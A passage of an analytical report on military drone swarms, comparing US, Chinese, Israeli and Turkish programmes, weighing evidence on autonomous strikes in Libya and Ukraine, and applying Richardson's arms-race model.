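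The arrangement lets soldiers test a product and get changes quickly, but it also gives everyone involved a reason to advertise the results. Experts told 1News (2026) that foreign governments buy Israeli weapons partly because the IDF has already used them in battle. Elbit describes Legion-X as "battle-tested", and Sarig made his remark about swarms at a conference whose listed participants included foreign investors and an executive from the German arms company Rheinmetall. Israel's arms exports reached $19.2 billion in 2025, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026).

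Drones are now a small part of that boom. They made up about a quarter of export agreements in 2022, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2023). According to the ministry's *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026), their share in 2025 was 4 per cent, or about $770 million, while missiles, rockets and air defences made up 29 per cent. Command and communication systems, which may include swarm software, made up another 7 per cent. There is an export incentive, but most customers probably come to Israel for products other than swarms.

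The IDF's own needs seem a stronger motive. By January 2025 the war had killed 891 Israeli soldiers, and the army had called up about 360,000 reservists. Officials hoped a new AI and autonomy office would let the army fight with fewer people and less money, according to Greenberg (2025), in *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research*.

Israeli swarm units have long prepared to fight Hezbollah, the armed movement in Lebanon. The paratroopers' commander treated Gaza in 2021 as a trial run for a war in the north against Hezbollah, a stronger opponent that also hides its launchers. By 2026 Hezbollah was causing serious trouble with much simpler drones. Some trail a fibre-optic cable that carries their signals, so radio jamming doesn't work on them. Israel Hayom reports that in May the IDF was looking for ways to stop a possible Hezbollah swarm, and that soldiers were meanwhile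 hanging improvised nets over their vehicles.

Demand is therefore growing for defences as well as for attack drones. In autumn 2026 the IDF was setting up a corps to counter low-flying drones, The Jerusalem Post reported in *New IDF corps to be established to counter low-altitude drone threats*. The IDF also planned a separate branch for uncrewed systems and AI, which Zamir expected to be running by early December (Swan, 2026, in *Robotics wars*). Sky News Arabia reported that the army was still working to establish the branch when Zamir spoke about it at the start of December.

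## What is Turkey building, and how autonomous is it?

Turkey is best known for exporting armed drones, each operated by a crew on the ground. In 2026, two Turkish companies, STM and Baykar, also flew groups of up to 20 drones together and hit targets with some of them. They did this in tests and exercises, not combat, and most public information about how the drones coordinated comes from the companies.

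Baykar's Bayraktar TB2, which established Turkey's reputation as a drone maker, has gone to 36 countries and the larger Akıncı to 16, according to Quwa's *Baykar Doubles K2 Kamikaze Drone Swarm to Ten Aircraft* (2026). Software does much of the flying, but a crew directs each aircraft and its weapons. When Turkey used several armed drones against Syrian government forces in early 2020, press reports called them a swarm, although each had its own crew.

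The state procurement agency, known by its Turkish initials SSB, oversees much of this work and has backed swarms of boats as well as aircraft. The main flights of 2026 were:

| Date | Drones | What they did, by the companies' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| January (announced on the 27th) | 20 Kargu (STM) | Split up among three targets and struck them together |
| 13–14 March | 5 K2 (Baykar) | Flew in several formations |
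| 17 April | 5 K2 and 10 Sivrisinek (Baykar) | Flew together, one group below the other |
| 20 May | 20 Kargu | Shared out targets and struck them together at night |
| 1 August | 10 K2 | Took off together, held formation and landed in sequence |
| October (reported on the 13th) | 20 Sivrisinek | Flew as a swarm, which ten then left to hit targets |
| October (reported on the 14th) | 20 Kargu | Split into two groups of ten and struck together |

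### STM's Kargu

The Kargu is a quadcopter that explodes on its target, and one soldier can carry it. Janes lists its range as 10 kilometres and its flight time as just over 30 minutes, so it is a weapon for the front line.

STM (2026) says that in the January test the drones flew to the area by themselves, divided into three groups and attacked "upon a single operator command". This is a fairly clear case of one-to-many control, in which software divided up the drones and a person decided when they would strike. STM's account leaves unclear who had chosen the three targets and how well the operator could see them before releasing 20 warheads with one command.

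STM (2026) describes the May attack, part of the international exercise EFES-2026 near İzmir, as more autonomous. The drones detected and classified targets themselves, and STM's general manager, Özgür Güleryüz, spoke of the targets' "fully autonomous destruction". STM says that one operator controlled the swarm but mentions no command before the strike. The operator may have given one that STM left out, since a company advertising autonomy has little reason to mention it. If no one approved the targets, the swarm was an autonomous weapon system.

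STM also says that its drones can choose targets to suit their warheads, so that anti-personnel drones attack people and armour-piercing ones attack vehicles. STM claims only that the drones can tell people from vehicles, which is much easier than telling a soldier from a civilian or from a soldier who is surrendering.

The Kargu swarm has no central computer. Each drone makes its own decisions and exchanges targets with the others, and STM says the drones also adjust their routes in flight. This decentralised design should survive losses well. STM says the January swarm kept going "even when certain elements became inoperative", but it also says in the same announcement that the 20 drones struck their targets with direct hits. If all 20 did, no drone had to cover for a lost one. A better test would be to disable five drones on the way and see whether the other 15 still covered every target.

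Jamming is a further gap. STM lists an antenna that resists jamming of satellite navigation and software that can navigate without satellites. Both help a drone to know where it is, but neither protects the radio links through which the drones share targets. None of STM's accounts of the three tests describes an attempt to jam those links.

Turkey's defence minister, its chief of the general staff and foreign delegations watched a test in May, so it is hard to doubt that the drones flew and exploded. But the observers couldn't tell by watching whether the drones were coordinating. Army Recognition's account of the January test also relies on STM's statements and pictures.

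STM's claims to be first should also be treated with some caution. In January it called the test a first for Turkey and said that a few other countries had similar abilities. It later called the same test a "global first", while its May statement used that label for the May attack. The drones do seem to work repeatedly. In October another 20 took off after enemy infantry had already been located in the exercise scenario, according to Bulut Kartal (2026), in *STM’nin sürü İHA'ları Ateş Serbest-2026'ya damga vurdu*, a report based on a company statement. Three successes with 20 drones are good evidence that the system is reliable on a test range, but not that it can control larger numbers. STM's next aim is a mixed swarm of aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines.

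### Baykar's K2 and Sivrisinek

Baykar builds much larger one-way drones. The K2 has a wingspan of 10 metres, weighs up to 800 kilograms at take-off and carries a 200-kilogram warhead, according to C4ISRNET (2026). Baykar claims a range of more than 2,000 kilometres and a cruising speed of over 200 km/h, so the drone could take up to ten hours to reach a target 2,000 kilometres away.

Baykar hasn't published a price for the K2, but Quwa cites an estimate of $60,000 to $100,000. By that estimate, ten K2s would cost at most $1 million and carry two tonnes of explosives, more than twice the load of a thousand early Coyotes for a fifteenth of the price. But the defender would have only ten drones to shoot down, each big and slow.

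The first flights were mainly exercises in formation. Baykar's *K2 KAMIKAZE UAV TAKES THE FIELD* (2026) calls the March flights "intelligent swarm autonomy" tests, in which five aircraft moved between patterns such as a line and an echelon. Quwa judges that the August flight established only that ten K2s could hold their positions relative to one another. It says onboard software did this without continuous input from an operator. That is more than the drones in a typical light show do, but the K2s did not have to divide tasks among themselves.

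The April demonstration was more ambitious, at least as Baykar (2026) describes it, with automatic target detection and strikes as well as swarm flight. Three larger Baykar drones flew alongside. Quwa describes them as providing surveillance for the attackers, but Baykar says only that they accompanied the swarm and recorded it.

October's exercise came closest to an attack. Twenty Sivrisinek ("mosquito") drones flew as a swarm, and ten left it and hit their targets, according to Anadolu Agency's *SİVRİSİNEK'lerden Ateş Serbest-2026 Tatbikatı'nda sürü uçuşu ve tam isabetli operasyon* (2026). The state news agency took this from a social media post by Baykar's general manager, Haluk Bayraktar. The agency adds that the drones can share targets with one another, but Bayraktar didn't say in the post whether they did so here. The swarm divided the work itself only if the drones chose which ten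 would attack, based on their positions and fuel, rather than following an operator's choice or a plan set before take-off.

In a test reported in November, Baykar also had a TB2 carry 16 small Skydagger attack drones, according to OnAlert's *Τουρκία: TB2 Bayraktar εξοπλίστηκε με 16 FPV drones «καμικάζι» Skydagger σε δοκιμή* (2026). Like China's Jiu Tian, such a carrier could bring short-range drones much closer to distant targets. But the Skydagger is an FPV drone, which a pilot normally steers through its camera, so without more autonomy, using all 16 at once would take 16 pilots.

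K-SWARM, a joint programme with the Italian company Leonardo, is not yet a swarm, despite its name. *Leonardo and Baykar complete first K-SWARM live flight tests in Türkiye* (Singsit, 2026) describes its purpose as better coordination between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In the first live test, reported in June, Baykar's uncrewed jet Kızılelma took off by itself and joined a crewed M-346 in formation, according to TechNews' *義大利 M-346 搭配土耳其 Kizilelma 無人機首測成功，AI 自主編隊成焦點* (2026). That is useful for a future air force, but the test involved only one drone.

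### HAVELSAN, ASELSAN and Turkish Aerospace

A foundation linked to the armed forces holds a majority stake in each of these three companies. HAVELSAN specialises in military software. Its "Digital Troops" concept combines its Baha drones and Barkan ground vehicles in one team, an approach similar to that of Elbit's Legion-X.

ASELSAN makes radars, radios and the cameras that many Turkish drones use to find targets. In a project with SSB, it has also developed the Albatros-S, a small uncrewed boat designed to operate in swarms. Turkish Aerospace builds two large armed drones, the Anka and Aksungur, and a jet-powered flying wing called Anka-3. Crews operate the Anka and Aksungur individually, as they do the TB2.

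### In service, on order or only shown

STM says its Kargu has been in Turkish service since 2018 and its Boyga, which drops an 81-millimetre munition, since 2022. Defence Industry Europe reports that Alpagu, a loitering munition weighing under two kilograms, has also joined the inventory. Drones from another Turkish company, DASAL, have joined it too. DASAL's Mikon drones kept up a smokescreen for about 15 minutes at the October exercise, according to Anadolu Agency's *DASAL'ın insansız sistemleri Ateş Serbest 2026 Tatbikatı'nda operasyonel yeteneklerini sergiledi* (2026).

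The Kargu drone is in service, but its swarm capability may not be. STM says that the Kargu is "capable of swarm operations", but hasn't announced whether the army has bought the swarm software or trained ordinary units to use it. The K2 was further from service. Quwa notes that by August neither Baykar nor SSB had announced a production contract, a Turkish order or a foreign buyer.

The K2 may also change before its first sale. TRT Haber's *K2 Kamikaze İHA kamikaze kullanımına yeni bir boyut kattı* reports a test in which the K2 used a separate munition, the AZAK E6, to show that the aircraft could be reused. A K2 that returns is no longer a one-way drone, and Lanchester's square law would fit it better.

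### What the UN report says about Libya

Long before the swarm tests, the Kargu became famous for its use in Libya, where it may or may not have acted without human control. In 2020 Turkey was supporting Libya's UN-recognised government in Tripoli against the commander Khalifa Haftar's forces. The Tripoli government announced an offensive on 27 March, and Haftar's troops later retreated from the capital.

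A year later, the UN panel that monitors the arms embargo on Libya published its findings in *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). In paragraph 63, reproduced in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel says that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It adds that these weapons could attack without a data link to their operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

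This claim is stronger about what the weapons could do than about what they did. The word "or" leaves it unclear which attacks the Kargu carried out. Attacking without a data link also doesn't prove that the software selected the target. If an operator marks a truck on the screen and the Kargu follows it after losing contact, a person selected the target. If the operator instead sends the drone to search a road and hit any truck it recognises, the software selected it. The panel's word "find" suggests the second case, but the paragraph doesn't describe a particular attack in which this happened.

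The report is also unclear about deaths. A second passage says that drones and autonomous weapons continually harassed the retreating forces, and mentions "significant casualties". A Verge article reprinted by the ICRC interprets these as casualties among Haftar's troops, but notes that the report doesn't explicitly say autonomous weapons killed anyone. The casualties may even be air-defence vehicles, which the full passage mentions in the preceding sentence. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, likewise refers to a "possible use" and finds no definite statement that such systems killed people.

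UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* summarises the report as saying that government fighters used Kargu-2s to strike a retreating column. The panel's "or" does not support so firm a claim, but the article is right that the case exposed how little agreement there was on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Utrecht University points out that the report gives the subject only a few lines.

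STM denied the account. Güleryüz told reporters that the Kargu attacks only after "a manual operator pressing a button", according to EurAsian Times. This doesn't establish whether a person chooses the target, because the button could either approve a target or start a search in which the drone picks its own. İsmail Demir, who then headed SSB, said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* adds that the allegation came from people whose names the panel kept confidential. Demir's description of Turkish procedure is less relevant here because the UN report attributes the offensive to Libyan forces.

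In its denial, STM insisted that an operator had to press a button for the Kargu to attack, but in 2026 the company advertises "fully autonomous" attacks. The software may have changed a great deal in six years, so the advertising doesn't show what the Kargu did in Libya. On the public evidence, someone probably used Kargus there, and the drones may have been set to find targets without an operator. It is not known whether any of them chose and killed a person. The passages also don't mention any coordination between Kargus, so the case is evidence about autonomy but not about swarms.

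### Why Turkey builds its own

Turkey developed its drone industry largely because other countries refused to supply it. The United States would not sell it armed Predators or Reapers, and the unarmed Herons Turkey bought from Israel arrived late. Later embargoes on parts gave Turkey another reason to make its own. STM stresses that its swarm algorithms are "fully indigenous", partly as advertising and partly to assure the army that no foreign government can withhold them. Turkey still faces that risk with other weapons. In 2026 its new fighter, the KAAN, depended on American engines whose export needed clearance from the US Congress, Quwa reports.

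The army's most pressing use for drones was its war with the PKK, a Kurdish armed group it had fought since 1984. Small groups of fighters in the mountains are hard to find, so a drone that can watch a valley for a day and then strike is well suited to that war. But the PKK had no serious air defences for a swarm to saturate, and in May 2025 it announced that it would disband. The war therefore explains Turkey's interest in the TB2 and the single Kargu much better than its interest in swarms.

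Regional rivalry fits the newer drones better. Turkey has long-standing disputes with Greece over the Aegean Sea and Cyprus, and its relations with Israel have deteriorated badly since 2023. If its claimed range is accurate, the K2 could reach both countries from Turkish territory, and both have air defences that a large group of drones might exhaust. Baykar doesn't name an intended enemy, so the link to these rivalries is an inference from the design. A long-range drone also appeals to foreign buyers with rivals of their own.

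Exports matter a great deal to the companies. Baykar earns most of its revenue abroad, and its timing in 2026 suggests it had customers in mind. It demonstrated the K2 and Sivrisinek on 17 April, publicised the flight a week later and displayed both at an Istanbul arms fair from 5 May. Foreign officers were in the audience for the Kargu attack that month.

### Where the drones have gone

STM says it has exported the Kargu to 15 countries on four continents, and Janes has reported the first sale of the Kargu and Alpagu to a European customer. These buyers have a weapon that can recognise and follow targets, but STM's figure doesn't show how many also bought the swarm software. The TB2's 36 buyers could also buy the newer drones because, as Quwa points out, Baykar presents the K2 and Sivrisinek as additions to aircraft these countries already fly.

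Production is also spreading abroad. Baykar plans to make the Sivrisinek in Azerbaijan as well as Turkey, according to *BAYKAR'ın 1000 kilometre menzilli SİVRİSİNEK'i ADEX 2026'da sergilendi* (Bulut, 2026). If that happens, Azerbaijan will be building a drone designed to share targets within a swarm. Earlier agreements covered the older kind of drone. Kazakhstan agreed in 2022 to produce the Anka, and Saudi Arabia's 2023 purchase of the Akıncı included plans to manufacture it locally. In Italy, Baykar's joint venture with Leonardo declared itself fully operational in July 2026.

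In May 2026 the UN panel again listed Turkey among the states that had breached the arms embargo on Libya, along with Belarus, Egypt, Italy and Pakistan, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026).

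## How do the four programmes compare, and how much is proven?

Turkey has flown 20 drones together in front of foreign officers. Chinese state television credits one soldier with controlling 200, but names no outside witness. A larger reported swarm isn't necessarily a greater achievement, so each entry in the table has a letter showing its type of evidence: I for independent observation, O for an official record, C for a company's claim, T for Chinese state television, and A for an analyst's judgement or an inference from the design.

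| | United States | China | Israel | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Deny sea and air to an enemy with many cheap drones (O) | Exhaust air defences and hit command posts (A) | Find hidden launchers and fight in towns with fewer soldiers (O) | Hit front-line targets with the Kargu and distant ones with the K2 (C) |
| Intended opponent | China (O) | Taiwan and US forces in the region (A) | Hamas and Hezbollah (O) | Not named; possibly Greece or Israel (A) |
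| Main builders | Private firms under Pentagon contracts (O) | CETC and the National University of Defense Technology (T) | Elbit and XTEND, with the defence ministry (O) | STM and Baykar, with the procurement agency SSB (C) |
| Most drones flown together | 130 (C); 103 (O); 5 (I) | 119 (C); possibly 200 (T) | 3 to 5 (C); a few, with two ground vehicles (I) | 20, with foreign officers watching (C) |
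| Operators | 1 for 130 (C); 1 for 5 (I) | 1 for 200 (T) | 1 for 3 to 5 (C) | 1 for 20 (C) |
| Stage reached | Live-fire tests and software contests (O) | Launch trucks shown (T); some army units have trained with swarms (A) | Army has ordered drones that can join swarms (O) | Kargu in service; swarms shown in exercises (C) |
| Swarms in combat | None known | None known | Gaza, 2021, though coordination between the drones is uncertain (O) | None known; Kargus reportedly used in Libya (O) |
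| Exports | Drone software to European armies and Taiwan (C) | Swarm sales unclear | About $770 million of drones in 2025 (O); swarm share unknown | Kargu to 15 countries (C); swarm share unknown |

The US figures for swarm size are smaller where the evidence is better. Raytheon claims 130 drones and the Pentagon recorded 103, but the best description by an outsider involves five. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, describes a demonstration on a Maryland farm by Auterion, a drone software company. The operator zoomed in on a Cold War tank through the lead drone's camera, picked five points on it and pressed one button. Five quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosives then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another. One person directed all five drones but also chose every aiming point, so the drones had little to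 decide together.

### CETC's five capabilities

The state company behind China's Atlas system has itself warned against judging swarms by their size. In September 2026 CETC's research institute wrote that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat, according to Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The institute would assess five capabilities:

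- survivability, or whether the swarm keeps working after losses, jamming and broken links;
- situational awareness, or whether the drones can find and identify targets together;
- planning and decision-making, which covers formations, routes and the division of tasks;
- mission execution, from reconnaissance through the strike to checking the damage;
- autonomous learning and evolution, or whether the swarm improves with experience.

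The institute reports significant Chinese progress on all five. CETC sells swarms, so its reports of progress are weak evidence, but the gaps it admits are more believable.

It says that swarms of identical drones can recover from losses and interference, while mixed swarms of aircraft, ground vehicles and boats still struggle to do so. According to DroneXL, Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the National University of Defense Technology, told state television that drones in the university's January 2026 test could plan their own routes and keep searching an area despite interference. The United States has older but somewhat better evidence that its swarms can survive such conditions. DARPA reported that the drones in its 2018 CODE trials carried on when communications failed, though at most six of them were real. STM and Elbit also say their systems can cope with losses or broken links, but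 the accounts of the Kargu tests and Elbit's 2023 demonstration don't mention jamming.

The most informative test of situational awareness was a Pentagon contest in June 2026 called Swarm Forge, in which drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some failed, proposing to attack white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations. The human commanders rejected the targets. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the drones had probably fallen back on earlier training, in which they learned to spot white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert. The American drones look worse than the Chinese and Turkish ones only because CETC and STM have publicised successes. An error in a realistic test is better evidence about target recognition than Atlas's single correct choice among three vehicles. CETC concedes that its swarms need to get better at recognising small targets in cluttered surroundings.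 Israel largely avoided the problem in Gaza in 2021 by having soldiers assess the targets.

China and Turkey make the strongest claims about dividing tasks among drones. CETC says China has fully mastered task division for large groups of fixed-wing drones but is still exploring how they should respond to an enemy's tactics. STM says that 20 Kargus split up among three targets. The comparable American test was smaller. In January 2026 in Florida, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets with live warheads, according to Auterion (2026). The targets were inflatable tanks. According to Army Recognition, the operator set the objectives and authorised the use of force, while software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final approach. There are only six ways to pair three drones with three targets, so even a perfect result shows little about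 harder problems. Auterion called the test a global first, and STM has said the same of its own test.

Turkey has the best test record for carrying out missions, with three reported attacks by 20 Kargus in 2026. Israel is the only one of the four known to have used what may have been a drone swarm in battle. In the United States, the Pentagon official said no company in Swarm Forge could yet do everything the Pentagon needed, so the Pentagon planned to combine the work of several. China's CETC admits to gaps in coordinating air, ground and sea vehicles. Israel's Elbit sells Legion-X to coordinate all three, and a reporter has watched it direct drones and ground vehicles together, but only a handful of them.

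There is little public evidence that any of the four has a swarm that learns during a mission. CETC describes such fully autonomous learning as the next frontier. A swarm that retrained itself at the front could learn a false association like the one with the white pickups, with no engineer there to notice. For now, people do most of the learning, as when Elbit and Israeli paratroopers adjusted their drones during the fighting in 2021.

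### What "one operator, 200 drones" means

A soldier who controls 200 drones sets objectives and watches a screen, while software flies the drones and divides tasks among them. DroneXL points out that if this automation fails mid-mission, no person can manage 200 separate flight paths. It says the Chinese footage shows 200 drones launched at once from several vehicles, but it relies on press reports of the broadcast, so the number that flew is uncertain.

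The number of drones one person can supervise has still grown a lot. A 2007 study predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the number possible today at 100. According to Scientific American, DARPA hoped its OFFSET programme would eventually let one person direct 250. By Raytheon's count, the programme reached 130 real drones.

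But the ratio counts only the operator. If the Chinese drones came from trucks like Swarm-2, which holds 48, launching 200 would take five trucks and their crews. In Ukraine, a typical swarm using software from the company Swarmer has three drones and a crew of three: an operator, a planner and a navigator. That is one person per drone, though the ratio would improve if the same crew could handle eight drones.

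The ratio also doesn't measure how carefully anyone checks the targets. Spending 15 seconds on each of 200 targets would take an operator 50 minutes, longer than a Kargu can stay in the air. The operator would have to approve targets in batches or let the software choose. In Swarm Forge, drones can find and attack a target autonomously, but a commander confirms the choice. That check caught the white pickups. But it requires a working link, and the ratio doesn't show what the drones will do if jamming cuts that link.

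In Ukraine's cargo flights, a single manual step can limit how many drones one operator can handle. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator marks an area on a map, and software plots routes for a group of drones that fly without satellite navigation. The operator switches between drones with one click and flies each one manually only in the final minutes. The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. But if each drone needed three minutes of manual flying, one person could complete at most 20 deliveries an hour, however many drones were in the air. The software keeps the drones from colliding, but the ministry doesn't describe them reacting to one another, so the flights are better evidence of one-to-many control than of a swarm.

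### Swarms in Ukraine

The best evidence of swarms in combat comes from Ukraine, partly from software made by Swarmer, which *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes as a US-based start-up. A common operation involves one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, each carrying up to 25 small bombs:

1. The operator marks an area in which to look for an enemy position, such as a trench.
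2. The reconnaissance drone searches the area, and the software marks possible targets in its video.
3. The operator picks a target and orders the strike.
4. The drones decide which bomber attacks and when, based on distance, battery charge and remaining bombs.
5. They keep attacking until they recognise that the target has been destroyed, unless the operator calls them off.

This counts as a swarm under the definition used here because the drones divide the attack among themselves. The operator can transmit to them as rarely as once a minute, which makes the link harder for an enemy to find and jam. However, the drones can't dodge fire.

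A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the software more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and that others had used up to eight. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, which quotes the Journal's report, adds that Swarmer had tested it with up to 25. The software is designed for as many as 690 drones, about 86 times the largest number reported in combat. China's capacity figures deserve similar caution.

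The officer's account is more persuasive than the company's totals because he described what the drones did and gave modest numbers. Fink and Westlake, who say they develop such systems, write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but they don't say how many involved more than one drone. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, claims 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, but those drones worked alone. Militarnyi concludes that Russia and Ukraine are moving towards autonomous swarm warfare but that neither has achieved it at scale.

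### Russia's V2U

The evidence that Russian drones coordinate is weaker and comes largely from Ukrainian observers. Ukraine's military intelligence described a drone called the V2U in June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the drone can use AI to navigate and attack, but only that it "may" be able to swarm.

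*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the US think tank CSIS, makes firmer claims. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured V2U drones found enough computing power to run AI software but no equipment for an operator to control them. CSIS concludes that the V2U is a move towards full autonomy and that groups of them coordinate by visually detecting markings on one another. Such coordination would resemble the flocking that Craig Reynolds simulated.

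In one attack that fits this description, a Ukrainian observer described seven V2Us, one with colourful markings on its wings, circling over the village of Velykyi Burluk. They then reportedly dived at cars and people in the market place, according to Calibre Defence. The drones may have circled to gather before attacking in sequence, but seven drones each ordered to circle the same point would look much the same from the ground. The missing radio is good evidence that no one was steering the drones, but it doesn't show that they were coordinating.

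Rostec, a Russian state arms company, has also announced a system for coordinated drone strikes based on its Supercam reconnaissance aircraft (Khomenko, *Russia Develops Coordinated Drone Swarm System Based on Supercam UAVs*). This is a manufacturer's claim, much like those of STM and CETC.

### The reports of fully autonomous killing

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine without a person approving the attack. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, *Line Crossed?* (2026), Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they met, and two Russian soldiers died. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), also in Small Wars Journal, adds that the drones cut their communications link and searched for targets with onboard AI.

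The claim in both articles comes from one man, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He was in a position to know, but he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Neither article explains how anyone found out what the drones attacked after the link was cut.

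The claim is plausible, because the software needed to recognise a person and fly at them already exists. It is more explicit than the UN panel's account of the Kargu in Libya, but it comes from a single source with a stake in it. It also isn't good evidence about swarms, because the second article calls the ten drones a "small swarm" without describing any coordination between them, and drones that each attack whatever they find don't need to coordinate.

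### Why large salvos and Spiderweb don't count

Iran's attack on Israel in June 2025 was far larger than any swarm reported in Ukraine, but the drones followed preset routes. If an Israeli fighter shot down the drone heading for a radar, the others would have had no information that the radar was still standing, and none could have replaced the lost drone.

Drones that arrive together may only be following synchronised plans, as Militarnyi points out. A radio link between them would be somewhat better evidence of coordination in flight, though they might use it only to relay video. The most convincing evidence would be a flight record showing that after one drone was shot down, another changed course to attack the first drone's target.

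Some Russian attacks may be getting closer to this. In RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026), the Ukrainian military expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi says that Russian drones now pass information to each other in flight and can change their routes. Three months later, Militarnyi found no public evidence of hundreds of Shaheds reassigning targets after losses. Both could be right if a few drones relay data while most still follow fixed routes.

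Operation Spiderweb also fails the test, because there is no sign that its drones coordinated in flight. Ukraine's security service claims to have hit 41 aircraft, while conservative counts cited by Scientific American put the number of bombers destroyed at a dozen or more. Even the lower figure far exceeds any military result publicly credited to a swarm. The operation relied on 18 months of planning, which suggests that a state can do great damage with many drones before it masters coordinating them in flight.

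### Who leads in what

China can very probably produce more small drones than any of the other three countries. DJI alone makes millions of drones, while the Pentagon missed Replicator's delivery goal and plans to bring its Drone Dominance orders to about 90,000. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Ukraine's battlefield drone experience heads to America* that US military drone production trails even Ukraine's by millions a year. We can be much less sure how many military swarm drones China could build.

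No country has a clear lead in software. The United States has the best-documented research, including work on coping with lost communications, and its companies are learning from the war in Ukraine. Turkey has the better public record of repeated live attacks by a large group of drones. China may be ahead in controlling big formations, but that judgement depends heavily on accounts from CETC and state television. Any overall ranking deserves low confidence, particularly since the most advanced work may be secret.

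Israel almost certainly has the most combat experience with drones working in teams under one operator, but the evidence that those teams were swarms is weak. Ukraine probably has more experience with swarms than any of the four countries, even if most of its swarms have only three drones.

Turkey probably leads in exports of armed drones. Most of the export figures come from the manufacturers, but the TB2 is used widely enough to make them broadly credible. They don't show that Turkey leads in exports of swarms.

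## Is this an arms race?

Simultaneous growth in the four programmes doesn't mean that they are driving each other. The United States and China come closest to an arms race in swarms, but there is still no proof that they meet every part of the strictest definition. Israel and Turkey seem to be responding mainly to regional enemies, to the war in Ukraine and, in Turkey's case, to foreign buyers.

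### What scholars mean by an arms race

An arms race is an abnormally fast build-up of arms by two or more rivals in response to each other. Establishing that one is under way therefore requires identifying the rivals and showing that each is arming abnormally fast because of the other.

The political scientist Michael Wallace gave a strict version of this definition in 1979. The rivals must have "roughly comparable" capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies, and their rivalry, rather than domestic politics, must cause the build-up. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, reaching 20 to 25 per cent in some cases. Spending doubles in about 14 years at 5 per cent annual growth and in just over three years at 25 per cent. Paul Scharre applies Wallace's definition to military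 AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank.

Other scholars use different thresholds or none. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, requires only a lasting rivalry between two hostile powers that leads them to acquire military capability competitively. A slow build-up could therefore meet Smith's definition of an arms race but not Wallace's.

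### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, developed the best-known model of how rivals respond to each other. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. At about the same time, Lanchester was modelling battles with a similar pair of equations. Smith distinguishes a Lanchester tradition of using mathematics to win wars from a Richardson tradition of using it to stop them.

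Let x and y be the levels of arms in countries A and B. Then

dx/dt = *k*y − *a*x + *g*

dy/dt = *l*x − *b*y + *h*

The left-hand side of each equation is the speed at which a country adds to its arms. In the first equation:

- *k*y is A's reaction to B's arms, and *k* measures how strongly A reacts;
- *a*x is "fatigue", the burden of the arms A already has, which holds back further growth;
- *g* is "grievance", the hostility or ambition that would lead A to arm even if B had no weapons. A negative *g* would represent goodwill.

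The letters *l*, *b* and *h* do the same jobs for B.

Suppose B permanently adds one unit of arms. A eventually raises its own level by *k*/*a* units, and B responds by adding *l*/*b* times that increase, or *kl*/*ab* units. The build-up settles if *ab* exceeds *kl*, because each round then adds less than the last, but if *kl* exceeds *ab*, each round adds more. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) interprets the condition for settling as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear.

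Take two identical countries with *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10. If *k* = *l* = 0.5, each round is a quarter the size of the one before, and both countries settle at 20. At that level, reaction adds 10, grievance adds 10 and fatigue takes away 20. If *k* = *l* = 1.2, each round is 1.44 times as large as the last. The only balance point is then at −50, which no country can reach, and both build-ups run away. Starting from no arms, with one unit of time as a year, each country would have:

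| Year | *k* = *l* = 0.5 | *k* = *l* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | 13 | 25 |
| 5 | 18 | 86 |
| 10 | 20 | 319 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,680 |

Fast growth in the early years is weak evidence of a runaway race. Even the pair of countries that settles at 20 increases its arms by about 60 per cent between the first and second years, because it starts from such a low level. By the tenth year its arms have almost stopped growing, while the other pair's are still growing by more than 25 per cent a year.

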